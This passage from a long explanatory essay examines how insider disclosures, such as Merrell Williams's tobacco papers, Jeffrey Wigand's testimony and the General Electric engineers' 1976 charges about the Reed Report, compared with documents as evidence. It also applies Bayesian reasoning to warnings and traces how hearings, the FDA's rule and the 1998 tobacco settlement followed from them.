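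Scruggs bought Williams a house and a 30-foot sailboat and gave him $3,000 a month for more than a year. At a deposition, a lawyer for Brown & Williamson pressed Williams on why anyone would pay him like that. The question was fair, and it would have hurt him badly if his evidence had been his own recollections. But his evidence was internal documents, such as the one Yeaman wrote in 1963, and the payments could not have influenced what they said.

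### The Minnesota archive

In August 1994 the state of Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued the major tobacco companies. The companies had to produce tens of millions of pages during discovery, the stage before an American civil trial when each side must give the other its relevant records. The settlement of May 1998 also required them to open the papers to the public at depositories in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. The University of California, San Francisco, later built a free, searchable online archive from this material. Brown & Williamson, which had gone to court to recover about 4,000 pages, later had a website of its own litigation documents. *Tobacco Industry Documents*, a web page from the CDC, the federal public health agency, linked to that site.

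The archive largely resolved the complaint about selection. Researchers could now follow a subject through several companies' files over decades, read the replies to a memo and check whether Williams's pages were typical. The companies had also produced these records themselves under court supervision, so researchers did not have to trust a clerk who had copied them in secret. The archive was still incomplete because discovery cannot recover papers a company has destroyed or conversations nobody wrote down.

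Minnesota's lawyers sued three months after Williams's papers became public, and the papers showed everyone suing the industry what kinds of records existed. The lawyers might still have demanded the files if Williams had copied nothing. Moore later said Williams's information had "changed the course" of the fight, according to the Associated Press' *Tobacco whistleblower dies in Mississippi* (2013). Moore had carried the papers to Washington himself, so he was not a neutral judge of their importance.

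### What a witness adds

Someone usually has to show that a document is genuine before a court will rely on it. An author or recipient can do this easily, but Williams, a clerk at an outside firm, had not seen anyone write the memos he copied. Brown & Williamson unintentionally helped him by suing for the return of the documents as its property, since it could not then easily claim they were forged.

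Witnesses can also explain what a document means, as Wigand did with the company's use of ammonia. They may be the only source for what nobody recorded, such as the conversations he described having with his chief executive. If a company expects lawsuits and lets lawyers control its research, the most revealing discussions may never reach its files, which makes witnesses more important.

Personal testimony also worked better on television than documents did. CBS could have filmed pages from the files in 1994, but Wigand's interview let viewers see a former head of research describe what the company had done to him.

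Despite these advantages, testimony relies on memory, and two honest people may remember the same meeting differently. A witness may also have a motive to exaggerate, and opposing lawyers can look for one in his finances, marriage or employment record. They can cross-examine him about anything he has said before, as Brown & Williamson could do with Wigand's earlier testimony about safer cigarettes. But cross-examination can let a truthful witness clear up a misunderstanding, while nobody can question a memo about what its author meant.

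The order of events in 1994 and 1995 allows a rough test of each kind of evidence alone. From May 1994 until the press named Wigand in November 1995, the Brown & Williamson papers led to hearings, front-page coverage and the five medical articles. Wigand was helping the Food and Drug Administration for part of that time, but the public did not know about him. DeNoble and Mele had testified in late April 1994, just before Waxman received the papers. They come closest to showing what witnesses could do without leaked files, although they also had their own nicotine paper, which a journal had accepted. Williams's papers arrived so soon afterwards that nobody can tell how much effect their testimony would have had by itself.

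### What the Reed Report contained

In the autumn of 1974, the chairman of General Electric asked Charles Reed, a senior vice-president, to work out how the company could make its nuclear reactors more competitive. Reed assembled nine scientists and engineers, seven of them from outside the nuclear division. They finished in the summer of 1975, while Minor, Hubbard and Bridenbaugh still worked at the company. General Electric (1978) described the result as a main report of about 140 pages with a 21-page summary, based on 713 pages of supporting studies.

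The task force concentrated on availability, the share of time a plant is able to run. Reed told Congress that large nuclear plants on one utility's system were available about 72 per cent of the time and that raising this to 85 per cent would be extremely valuable. The report stated that it "was not a safety review" and that the task force had found no reason to believe the company's reactors failed to meet safety requirements.

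It nevertheless contained frank criticism of the reactors' design, including some about safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the points again in 1987. Four of them show how differently an outsider and a regulator might interpret the same text. The BWR-6 was General Electric's newest reactor design in 1975.

| Point in the 1975 report | NRC's view of the danger in 1987 | What had happened since |
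|---|---|---|
| The BWR-6 design was incomplete, with important technical problems unresolved | None, because licensing would wait for the missing details | The NRC approved detailed designs before the first operating licence |
| A BWR-6 might have to run at 80 per cent of its intended power for part of each fuel cycle | None, because the loss was financial | New fuel and better calculations largely avoided the cuts |
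| Some parts inside the reactor might not last 40 years | Failure could hinder a shutdown but not prevent it | Inspectors found cracks in some internal parts, and two major components still seemed unlikely to last |
| All three types of containment needed more analysis, and two would probably need changes | Unexpected forces could damage the containment in an accident | Plant owners ran tests, fitted new equipment and strengthened structures |

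Containment is the structure meant to hold in radioactive material if a reactor fails, so the last point was serious by any standard.

### Twelve years of confidentiality

The NRC learned of the report on 21 August 1975, when General Electric officials mentioned it to the commission's chairman and another commissioner in a casual conversation at San Francisco airport. The public learned of it from congressional hearings the following February. Minor's resignation letter had not identified any suppressed report, but General Electric later complained that he and his two colleagues had implied in their testimony that this one contained undisclosed safety problems. They had therefore moved from giving expert opinion towards alleging that a fact had been concealed.

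Within a week of the opening hearing, two NRC staff members checked the allegation by reading the report at General Electric's offices in Washington. They found no new safety concerns and no sign that the company had failed to report a significant one. Staff of the congressional committee also read it in confidence, and the committee took no further action. The NRC did not keep a copy. Its general counsel agreed that the report was commercially sensitive and might leak from a government agency.

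In 1978 opponents of the proposed Black Fox nuclear plant in Oklahoma asked for the report so they could question General Electric's witnesses about it. A licensing board ordered the company to produce it. General Electric objected, but then gave the board a confidential copy and let the opponents' lawyers see relevant extracts. The board used the report to prepare questions for closed hearings.

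Citizens' groups then asked the NRC for the report under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records with certain exceptions. In October 1980 the commission voted to release it, and General Electric sued. Felton (1981), of the NRC, wrote to one applicant that a court order prevented the agency from sending him a copy. Judge Posner (1984) held in *General Electric Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the report was a government record under the Act, because the agency had obtained it for use in a formal proceeding. But the court sent the case back to the commission, which decided in July 1986 to keep the report secret because it wanted companies to continue making such studies and sharing the results with regulators.

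That is a reasonable argument for confidentiality, because engineers may soften their criticism if they expect an opponent to read it aloud in court. But a company with something to hide can make the same argument to avoid disclosure. One compromise, which the NRC had used in 1976, was to let regulators read such studies but keep them from competitors and the public. The public then had to trust the regulator's summary.

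The secrecy ended after General Electric and the owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio exchanged internal papers in another lawsuit and a newspaper obtained some of them. According to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, articles in the Cleveland Plain Dealer cited company papers recording that General Electric engineers had asked the company to stop selling certain reactors because they were unsafe. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (1987) records that General Electric released the Reed Report at a press conference on 24 July 1987.

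### Whether the Reed Report changed anything

Publishing the report changed little. The NRC concluded in 1987 that it raised no safety issue the agency did not already know about and gave no reason to restrict General Electric's plants. The NRC later refused a California environmental group's petition to have all of the company's reactors fixed or closed. According to NRC correspondence, the petition had cited the report.

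The report probably did not cause the important repairs to the containments. Engineers had found the additional forces through incidents at two German plants in 1972 and tests that began in 1973. General Electric may have improved its fuel or equipment partly because of Reed's recommendations, but its managers would have been acting on an internal study they had commissioned, not responding to an insider's disclosure.

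The NRC had a stake in the outcome. It had licensed these reactors, and some newspaper articles in 1987 suggested that it had conspired with General Electric to keep the report secret. Its review also found six safety-related issues in the report that were not among the 25 General Electric had identified in 1978, although the NRC said it had already known about those too. However, the staffs of three congressional committees looked into the report in the 1970s, and none of the committees pursued the matter.

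The tobacco papers were damaging because an ordinary reader could see that Yeaman's sentence contradicted the chief executive's sworn denial. The Reed Report allowed no such simple comparison. It listed problems that the regulator said it already knew about, and readers needed expert help to tell dangerous faults from expensive ones. General Electric's long fight to keep the report confidential may have made it look worse than it was.

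### The 2006 racketeering ruling

In August 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major tobacco companies had deceived the public for about fifty years. To prove fraud, the Justice Department had to show what the companies knew when they made their public statements. Wigand's first-hand knowledge of Brown & Williamson began in 1989 and DeNoble's of Philip Morris in 1980, so neither could testify from memory about what executives had believed in the 1950s and 1960s. Many of the people involved had died, so the companies' files must have supplied most of the evidence for those decades.

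For the 1980s and 1990s, it is harder to judge whether documents or testimony mattered more. DeNoble gave written evidence in the case about his experiments and the closing of his laboratory, and company records covered some of the same events. The judge had both and did not have to decide what she would have found with only one. Counting how often her opinion cites each kind of evidence would not show which mattered more, because a single credible witness can explain many documents.

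## Warnings of a concealed fact and warnings of a disputed risk

The judge in the tobacco case could test the charges against documents and witnesses, but most people who hear an insider's warning have neither. They still have good reason to give a specific charge of concealment more weight than an expert's alarm about a disputed risk, because others can expose a false charge more easily than a false alarm. But an alarm can justify a precaution even if it raises a listener's estimate of the danger only slightly.

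### Telling them apart

One way to classify warnings is by whether full access to an organisation's files and employees would settle the claim. A warning concerns a concealed fact if a neutral expert with that access could say whether the claim was true, and the organisation had known the answer and hidden or denied it. It concerns a disputed risk if competent experts with the same access would still disagree.

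Many warnings involve both a concealed fact and a disputed risk. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 1,000 a year, while the company tells the public it is 1 in a million. If a private company memo gives the engineer's figure, the estimate is still open to dispute, but the company's belief in it is a concealed fact. The memo would show that the company had misled the public. It would also be some evidence that the engineer was right, because companies have little reason to exaggerate the dangers of their own products. It would not be proof, since the engineer and whoever wrote the memo might have relied on the same poor data.

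A company may also hide a test result that, if published, would narrow the disagreement about a risk without ending it.

Official language can mislead people even when nobody hides anything. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of specialists that reviewed applications to build and run reactors, kept a list of safety questions common to many plants. In its report of 16 April 1976, the committee explained that it had marked some questions "resolved" only in an administrative sense and that technical work on them remained. Anyone could read this definition, but a person who heard only that a question was resolved would probably have thought the danger had gone.

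### A worked example

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for changing a belief in response to evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company has hidden a dangerous test failure, which is odds of 1 to 9. A former employee then names the test, the date and the manager who ordered staff to withhold the result. If such an allegation is 50 times more likely when it is true than when it is false, the odds become 50 to 9, which is a probability of 50/59, or about 85 per cent.

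Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an industry's product is unacceptably dangerous. Three engineers out of several hundred then resign and say that it is. If three such resignations are only twice as likely when the product is unacceptably dangerous than when it is not, the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability rises to 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

The ratio of 50 is based on the assumption that people rarely make false allegations of this kind, because a record or another witness could expose them. It should be lower if the accuser is anonymous, if nobody has the power to demand the record, or if the accuser could have honestly misunderstood it. With a ratio of 10, belief rises to only 53 per cent. If the listener's initial belief is only 1 per cent, a ratio of 50 raises it to 34 per cent. These figures are the probability that the company hid the failure,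 not that its product will hurt someone.

Checking an allegation can also weaken it. Suppose an investigator would find the record nine times out of ten if it existed. If the investigator looks and finds nothing, the listener's belief that it exists should fall from 85 to about 36 per cent. Two NRC staff members read the Reed Report in 1976 and found no new safety concerns, which gave anyone who trusted them a reason to be less suspicious of it.

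### Why the size of the workforce matters

General Electric's reply to the resignations, as TIME reported it, was that hundreds of people in the nuclear industry believed reactors could be safe. A simple model shows when such a reply has force. Suppose each engineer has a 0.4 per cent chance of resigning in protest if reactors are acceptably safe and a 0.8 per cent chance if they are not, and that each decides independently. When exactly three resign from a workforce of *N*, the likelihood ratio is:

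(0.008 / 0.004)³ × (0.992 / 0.996)^(*N* − 3)

The three resignations multiply the odds by 8. Each colleague who stays reduces them by only about 0.4 per cent, but several hundred together reduce them a great deal.

| Workforce | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 46% |
| 100 | 5.4 | 38% |
| 350 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 500 | 1.1 | 11% |

With 1,000 engineers, belief would fall below 2 per cent, because under the model a safe industry of that size would produce about four protest resignations. Nobody knows the true rates, so this result is a reason for caution about the model as well as about resignations as evidence. The General Electric engineers also did not decide independently. If all three left because of one joint decision, the factor of 8 drops to 2, and with a workforce of 350, belief falls to about 5 per cent.

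The model also assumes that one colleague's silence means much the same as another's. Some colleagues may share the concern but fear for their jobs. Congress took this possibility seriously at the NRC, and its audit agency, GAO, asked the commission's technical reviewers in a questionnaire whether they could express dissenting opinions without suffering for it. Others may raise concerns internally and see no need to leave. In March 1975 Stephen Hanauer, an NRC official, gave one of the commissioners a memo, *Technical Issues* (1975), that listed reactor safety issues he considered important. He described the list as his personal views.

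A listener would therefore learn more from an anonymous survey of informed colleagues than from a count of resignations. If half of those colleagues agreed with the people who left, a count of three resignations would greatly understate the concern. If nine in ten disagreed, the listener should be more sceptical of the warning. But the colleagues had similar training, used the same data and worked for the same industry, so their disagreement should count for less than hundreds of independent opinions would.

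### The charges before Congress

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear power for Congress, held hearings on the engineers' charges from 18 February to 4 March 1976. The committee's published record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), fills two volumes and 1,797 pages. It also covers Robert Pollard, the engineer who had resigned from the NRC and made separate charges about its safety reviews.

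The day before the hearings opened, the NRC's chairman, William Anders, asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards whether the four engineers had raised safety issues the committee did not know about, whether they had new information that called for regulatory action, and whether anything else they said justified changing the NRC's rules or research. The committee divided the engineers' charges among five working groups.

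The three General Electric engineers made much more specific claims to Congress than Minor had made in his letter. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Working Group No. 4* (1976), a transcript of a meeting on 25 March, shows that the company accepted many of the facts behind those claims but disputed what they meant. One claim concerned cracks in feedwater spargers, the pipes that distribute incoming water inside a reactor. General Electric had found cracks at six of the 20 plants it inspected. It agreed that operators could not detect a crack while a plant was running, but said a large failure would show up as uneven power. The company also acknowledged cracks in part of the control rod drives, but said that no drive had failed because of them and that drives had worked in tests for up to six times their expected life.

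The most revealing exchange was about the core spray, which pours water over the fuel if a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its coolant. The engineers said that General Electric tested the spray in cold air, that European tests showed rising steam could keep water from reaching the fuel, and that a weak spray could lead to a meltdown. General Electric thought they meant tests by a Swedish manufacturer, which had found in 1974 that steam could narrow the cone of water from a nozzle. When General Electric tested its own nozzles, it found that steam had a marked effect on some and almost none on others.

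The company argued that this did not endanger the reactor, because the water from many nozzles overlapped. It added that in all but its earliest plants, water rising from below would cool the fuel even without the spray. It denied relying on cold tests alone, because it had also tested single nozzles in steam. But it had not yet run its planned experiments on how neighbouring nozzles affected one another.

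Gail Ross, who managed licensing for the company's operating plants, told the meeting that the industry's critics had not found "a single new issue". But the working group's chairman had already said that parts of the core spray question were new to the committee. General Electric had known about the Swedish results since May 1974 and had told the NRC's staff, so it had not hidden the problem from its regulator. However, the minutes of a discussion between the company and the staff that September never reached the committee. The engineers brought the problem to the attention of the independent specialists who checked the regulator's work.

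The advisory committee's chairman, Moeller (1976), in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, told Congress that most of the four engineers' charges were not new to the committee. He listed six that were:

- acceleration of the concrete pedestal that supports the reactor
- sudden changes of temperature in the pedestal
- the possibility that firefighting could start a nuclear chain reaction in stored new fuel
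- outdated training simulators
- standard designs for control rooms
- recent core spray experiments

The NRC's staff had considered the first four and decided they were not a problem. They also concluded that the spray results raised no significant safety concern, though General Electric was still studying its oldest reactors.

On 31 March William Dircks, an NRC official, assured a New York congressman that the commission had discussed the three General Electric engineers' concerns with them and was giving those concerns "adequate consideration". The charges were old, which was a good answer to any claim of concealment. But their age did little to resolve a dispute about risk, because a danger can be just as serious after a regulator has known about it for years. Moeller acknowledged that the committee itself relied mainly on engineering judgment to decide how many unresolved problems were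 tolerable.

If a question affected many plants, the NRC could also label it generic and postpone it instead of settling it before licensing each plant. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC spokesperson who said in 1984 that the agency had created this category to accommodate the industry. POGO was campaigning against the NRC, but the quotation supports the engineers' suspicion that "under consideration" could mean a long wait.

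### What later events showed

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania confirmed the concern about control rooms and training. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve on the plant's second reactor stuck open. The operators, confused by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Investigators criticised the layout of the control room and the operators' training, and the manufacturer's simulator could not reproduce the conditions the operators had faced. These problems were close to Minor's work on control and instrumentation, but Moeller's list does not show which of the four engineers raised each issue. None of the four had predicted this sequence of events, and another company had designed the plant.

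Pollard also has a claim to vindication on containment isolation, the sealing of pipes that pass through the containment wall. *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (Pollard, 1976) listed it first among its examples of safety problems. At Three Mile Island the containment did not seal automatically when the accident began, and pumps moved water from it to another building.

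The engineers were also right that General Electric had not designed its Mark I containment for all the forces an accident could produce. In a Mark I, steam from a broken pipe passes into a ring-shaped chamber of water, which condenses it. The rush of air and steam can strike the chamber much harder than the designers had allowed for. Plant owners later strengthened the structures, but this is weak evidence that the engineers' warning caused the repairs, because the owners had already begun to study the problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS 1976 Letter Reports* lists a report on changes to the containment at Vermont Yankee dated 12 March 1976, eight days after the hearings ended. No unmodified Mark I ever had a major pipe break, so nobody can say whether the containment would have failed.

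In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where five of the six reactors had Mark I containments. Three cores melted, and radioactive material escaped. The containments failed after a long loss of cooling, not because of the sudden forces the three engineers had described in 1976. News reports recalled the engineers, and many people took the disaster as proof that they had been right. Fukushima does support a broader complaint that the Mark I had little margin for a severe accident, although a different containment might also have leaked after so long without cooling. In 2011 Bridenbaugh made the modest claim that even after the modifications a Mark I was "a little more susceptible" to losing containment.

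American plants still run on uranium, so Minor's prediction that they would have to turn to plutonium has not come true. The United States built far fewer reactors than planners expected, which reduced demand for uranium, but reactors elsewhere also run mainly on uranium. Minor's expertise was in control systems, not uranium supply, and the three men's claims that have held up best concerned equipment they had worked on.

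The charge about the core spray system is still untested, because no American boiling-water reactor has had a pipe break large enough to put the system to full use.

Their central claim, that reactors were unsafe, is the hardest to judge. American plants have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1976 without an accident known to have killed a member of the public through radiation. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor, but most studies have found no measurable effect on public health. If the chance of an accident that seriously harmed the public had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having none in 4,000 reactor-years would have been only about 2 per cent, so the true risk was probably lower.

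Moeller's committee had proposed a much stricter target for new reactors, less than 1 in a million. At 1 in a million, the chance of a clean record over 4,000 reactor-years is 99.6 per cent, and at 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the target, it is still 67 per cent. Half a century of operation therefore cannot show whether the plants met the committee's target. It is also an imperfect test of the reactors the engineers criticised, because owners modified many of them.

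### Acting on a disputed judgment

A warning can be worth acting on even if the listener thinks it is probably wrong. If a precaution would certainly prevent a harm, it is worth taking whenever it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. With $1 billion at stake, a 10 per cent risk justifies spending up to $100 million, and an 18 per cent risk up to $180 million. The three resignations in the worked example should therefore change the decision on a $150 million precaution, even though the listener still thinks the engineers are probably wrong.

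This is why the Thiokol engineers deserved to win their argument without proof. Waiting for warmer weather would have been a minor setback compared with losing a crew. The same reasoning gave weaker support to Proposition 15, because the measure could have closed every nuclear plant in California and made the state rely more on other power sources that had their own dangers.

Waiting for someone to reveal a concealed fact can be a serious mistake, because there may be nothing to reveal. In 1976 the NRC's staff already knew about the simulators and had decided they were not a problem. A leaked file could not have corrected that judgment. It took the accident at Three Mile Island to do so, and the industry then overhauled its training.

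But an expected loss can justify almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough, and officials who acted on every sincere warning would soon receive contradictory ones. They can reduce this difficulty by starting with measures that are cheap, easy to reverse or likely to produce better evidence. Owners of Mark I plants did something like this while they tested the containment. They kept the pressure higher in the chamber around the reactor than in the ring of water, which increased the safety margin without closing the plants. Moeller's committee accepted delays in fixing serious but improbable faults, provided the delays were short and only a few such faults were outstanding at once.

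## How hearings and lawsuits turned disclosures into policy

An official who thinks a warning justifies a precaution still needs the legal power to order one. In the American fight over tobacco, that power was harder to get than evidence. Insiders improved the evidence at several stages, but they could not give regulators the power to act on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded in 1996 that cigarette makers controlled nicotine for its effect on the body, but in 2000 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never let the agency regulate cigarettes. State lawsuits had produced binding limits on marketing in 1998, but Congress did not give the FDA authority over cigarettes until 2009, fifteen years after DeNoble and Mele testified.

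### Seven executives under oath

On 25 February 1994, FDA commissioner David Kessler replied to petitions from antismoking groups, writing that the agency might have a legal basis for regulating cigarettes as drugs. *Tobacco Unregulated* (Gilhooley, 2002), a review of Kessler's memoir, reports that one of his most important sources was Deep Cough, an anonymous R.J. Reynolds executive. Kessler hoped his letter would force Congress to decide what the FDA should do. Henry Waxman instead insisted that Kessler present his case at a hearing of Waxman's subcommittee, which he did on 25 March.

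Six days later Waxman released DeNoble's unpublished 1983 study and said he would ask the heads of seven tobacco companies to testify, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). They accepted and testified under oath on 14 April. Waxman called it the first time the companies' chief executives had testified together before Congress, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. Ron Wyden, a congressman from Oregon, asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive. Six said they believed it was not. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said it did not meet the classic definitions of addiction because it did not intoxicate people.

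Waxman did not need an insider to get those answers. The companies had denied addiction for years, and at the hearing their executives repeated the denials under oath and on television. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard told the subcommittee he stood by a deposition from the previous year in which he had doubted that smoking caused cancer.

Insiders made the denials harder to defend. In his opening statement, William Campbell of Philip Morris said that the company had not suppressed DeNoble's study, that other researchers had already published the main finding, and that the rats had shown no physical dependence when the nicotine stopped. He was right that DeNoble had found no withdrawal symptoms, but DeNoble later testified that this was the only study Philip Morris had encouraged him to publish.

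Subcommittee members also pressed the executives into promising to provide their animal research and internal memoranda. When Johnston refused to hand over trade secrets, he was threatened with a subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994).

A senator noted in the Congressional Record in February 1996 that the Justice Department was investigating whether the seven tobacco executives had committed perjury. The department ended its criminal investigation in 1999 without charging any of them. They had mostly testified about what they believed, which is hard to disprove.

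The publicity probably did the companies more damage in civil court. On 30 March 1994, two weeks before the executives testified, a Philip Morris lawyer warned the board that jurors might become more sceptical of the company's main defence, that smokers were responsible for their own choices. He was worried about the news coverage and what Kessler might do next. SourceWatch's *Privileged and Confidential Presentation to the Board* reproduces part of his speech.

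A committee's investigation can end when its chairman changes. Republicans won the House in November 1994, and Thomas Bliley of Virginia, who had defended the companies at the April hearing, became chairman of the full committee. Waxman could still read Philip Morris research into the Congressional Record in 1995, but he no longer controlled subpoenas. The committee called five chief executives back in January 1998. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998) pointed out that by then they had to respond to admissions by a rival company, Liggett, and to newly released industry documents.

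### What the FDA could learn without insiders

Federal law defined a drug partly as an article "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", so Kessler had to show what cigarette makers intended as well as what nicotine did. Kessler (2004) testified in *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler* that when an FDA official first suggested regulating tobacco, he looked at the official "as if he were crazy". Some of Kessler's staff called the idea a fool's errand. A small working group gathered evidence in 1992 and 1993, and the formal investigation began on 28 February 1994, after members of Congress asked Kessler to testify.

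Much of the best evidence came from public records and laboratory tests:

- **Patents.** Companies had patented ways to add nicotine to tobacco, filters and paper, and one way to make high-nicotine smoke less harsh. The executives replied that they had never used these methods to raise nicotine.
- **Government data.** Lorillard's Alexander Spears told Congress that nicotine levels followed tar levels. Figures from the Federal Trade Commission showed that average nicotine, weighted by sales, had risen since 1982 while tar had not. The commission had never looked for this pattern in its own data.
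- **Laboratory tests.** The FDA's laboratory in St. Louis found that nicotine varied about as little between cigarettes as a medicine does between tablets. In Philip Morris's Merit brand, nicotine made up 1.46 per cent of the tobacco in regular cigarettes and 1.99 per cent in the lightest version, which is about a third more.

Campbell told Congress that filters removed more tar than nicotine, so light cigarettes naturally had more nicotine relative to tar. Filters could explain measurements of smoke, but not a higher concentration of nicotine in the tobacco itself. FDA officials visiting Philip Morris's plant in Richmond heard that the ratio of tar to nicotine was always 15 to 1. That evening they calculated that one light brand's ratio was closer to 10 to 1, and the next day the company conceded that the ratio could vary. The industry later confirmed that it controlled nicotine largely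 by blending different leaves.

The FDA could therefore have shown without any insider's help that companies controlled nicotine. Insiders mainly helped it show why they did so. An unidentified source supplied Brown & Williamson's handbook for leaf blenders, which explained that ammonia released "free nicotine". The agency relied especially heavily on Merrell Williams's papers, which included Addison Yeaman's description of nicotine as an addictive drug.

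Even these sources emerged partly because of the investigation. Kessler told the radio programme Fresh Air that his team spoke to hundreds of people and went through thousands of documents before informants began to emerge. The FDA hired former FBI and Secret Service agents and gave informants code names such as "Veritas" and "Saint". According to Gilhooley, company lawyers had promised one informant a "living hell" if he broke his confidentiality agreement. The agency maintained that such agreements did not apply to law enforcement investigations, and it successfully resisted the industry's attempts to learn the informants' names.

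DeNoble's experience shows how much official protection could matter. In 1986, two years after leaving Philip Morris, he and Mele sent a journal two papers without the company's permission. A company lawyer warned DeNoble that any further breach of his agreement would "result in action being taken". One paper had already gone to press, but they withdrew the other, on rats giving themselves nicotine, for the second time. Their findings and contracts were the same in 1994, but they could describe the research to Congress because Waxman had persuaded Philip Morris to release them from their agreements.

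### The 1996 rule and the Supreme Court

The FDA proposed a rule in August 1995 and issued it a year later. It banned sales to anyone under 18, required photo identification from buyers under 27 and limited vending machines to adults-only places. It also prohibited billboards within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, banned brand names at sporting events, and restricted most print advertisements that young people might see to black-and-white text.

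Kessler, a paediatrician, thought that people who did not smoke as teenagers were unlikely to start later. President Clinton's consultant Dick Morris had also found in polls that a rule for children was the only politically safe one. Insiders had little to do with the decision to focus on children. They had told the FDA mostly about how companies controlled nicotine, but the rule set no limit on nicotine.

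In 1997 a federal judge in North Carolina agreed that the FDA could regulate tobacco but set aside its advertising limits. He thought the effects of nicotine were foreseeable enough to establish the companies' intent. Gilhooley notes that the judge did not consider executives' statements in internal documents "objective" enough to be evidence of that intent. His was the only court to accept the FDA's authority, and it did so without relying on the most famous insider material.

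An appeals court reversed his decision, and on 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four. Justice O'Connor (2000), in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, wrote for the majority. One of its main arguments ran as follows:

1. The FDA had found that cigarettes were dangerous and had no medical benefit.
2. Under the law the FDA was applying, it could not let companies sell such a product unless it was safe for its intended use.
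3. If the law covered cigarettes, the FDA would therefore have to ban them.
4. Congress had passed several laws on tobacco which showed that it did not intend a ban.

Conclusion: Congress had not given the FDA authority over cigarettes.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the FDA could consider the dangers of a ban, such as a black market in worse cigarettes, and choose a milder measure. Gilhooley, a former FDA lawyer, argued that Kessler had claimed too much power and that the Court might have accepted a claim limited to smoking by young people. The narrower claim might have won over one more justice, but the companies could still have made the argument about a ban.

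The FDA lost the case, and better evidence would not have changed the result. In *Reply Brief for the Petitioners*, Solicitor General Seth Waxman pointed out that the companies no longer disputed before the Court that nicotine was highly addictive. Gottlieb (2000) reports in *Supreme Court rules that FDA cannot regulate tobacco industry* that O'Connor also wrote that the Court did not question how serious the problem was.

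### Mississippi's claim and the 1998 settlement

Mike Moore, Mississippi's attorney general, sued the tobacco companies on 23 May 1994, 17 days after he and Richard Scruggs took Williams's papers to Washington. Smokers had been suing the industry for forty years without collecting any damages, largely because jurors blamed them for choosing to smoke. Moore sued to recover what the state had spent treating poor patients with smoking-related illnesses, so his lawyers could argue that the plaintiff had never chosen to smoke.

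Mike Lewis, a small-town Mississippi lawyer, had suggested this approach to Moore in 1993, so the state would probably have sued even if Williams had copied nothing. The papers and Wigand's deposition strengthened the case and may have encouraged other states to join. The FDA's investigation also helped. Kessler met Moore and Scruggs and found that it had encouraged them. FDA staff obtained R.J. Reynolds documents through lawyers who were suing the industry.

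Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, broke with the others in March 1996 by settling with five states. A year later it settled with 22, admitted that smoking was addictive and caused disease, and agreed to hand over documents. Liggett could not easily afford years of litigation, and its owner was trying to gain control of R.J. Reynolds's parent company. His decision to settle may have put more pressure on the other companies than any individual witness did.

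In June 1997 the tobacco companies and state officials proposed a national settlement of $368.5 billion. The companies would have accepted many of the FDA's restrictions in return for limits on future lawsuits. The plan needed an act of Congress, and Kessler urged Congress to reject it because it would have given the companies legal protection and restricted the FDA. A later bill failed in the Senate in June 1998. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for a total of about $40 billion.

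The other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies on 23 November 1998. It did not need approval from Congress. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to continue paying after that. They also had to:

- stop advertising on billboards and public transport
- stop using cartoon characters and selling clothing with cigarette brand names
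- limit each company to one brand-name sponsorship a year
- close the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying organisation, and the Council for Tobacco Research
- pay for a new foundation to discourage young people from smoking

The settlement restricted billboards more than the FDA's rule did, but it omitted the rule's limits on vending machines and its requirement for text-only advertisements. The companies' consent mattered because courts might not have let a government impose the same terms. In 2001, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds.

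The companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a packet, so smokers paid much of the bill. Most states spent little of the money on preventing smoking. The higher prices probably discouraged some teenagers from smoking. The share of high-school students who smoked fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 22 per cent in 2003, although cigarette taxes and anti-smoking advertising also increased in those years.

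Without insiders, the states would probably have sued and settled later, or for less. Court-ordered discovery would still have produced most of the companies' files, but Williams's papers reduced the risk that a judge would dismiss the early cases before discovery began.

### The racketeering judgment and the 2009 Act

The Justice Department brought its civil racketeering case against the tobacco companies in September 1999. It sought $280 billion in past profits, but in 2005 an appeals court held that the racketeering law allowed only orders to prevent future violations. Judge Gladys Kessler therefore could not make the companies pay for fifty years of deception. In 2006 she prohibited descriptions such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections, including a statement that they had designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction. Appeals over the wording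 and other issues delayed the first corrective advertisements until November 2017.

David Kessler testified in the case about what the FDA had found. DeNoble testified that he could not remember seeing a company document on nicotine research that mentioned taste, which made it harder for Philip Morris to claim that its scientists had studied nicotine for its taste. The company files would probably have proved fraud even without DeNoble's testimony.

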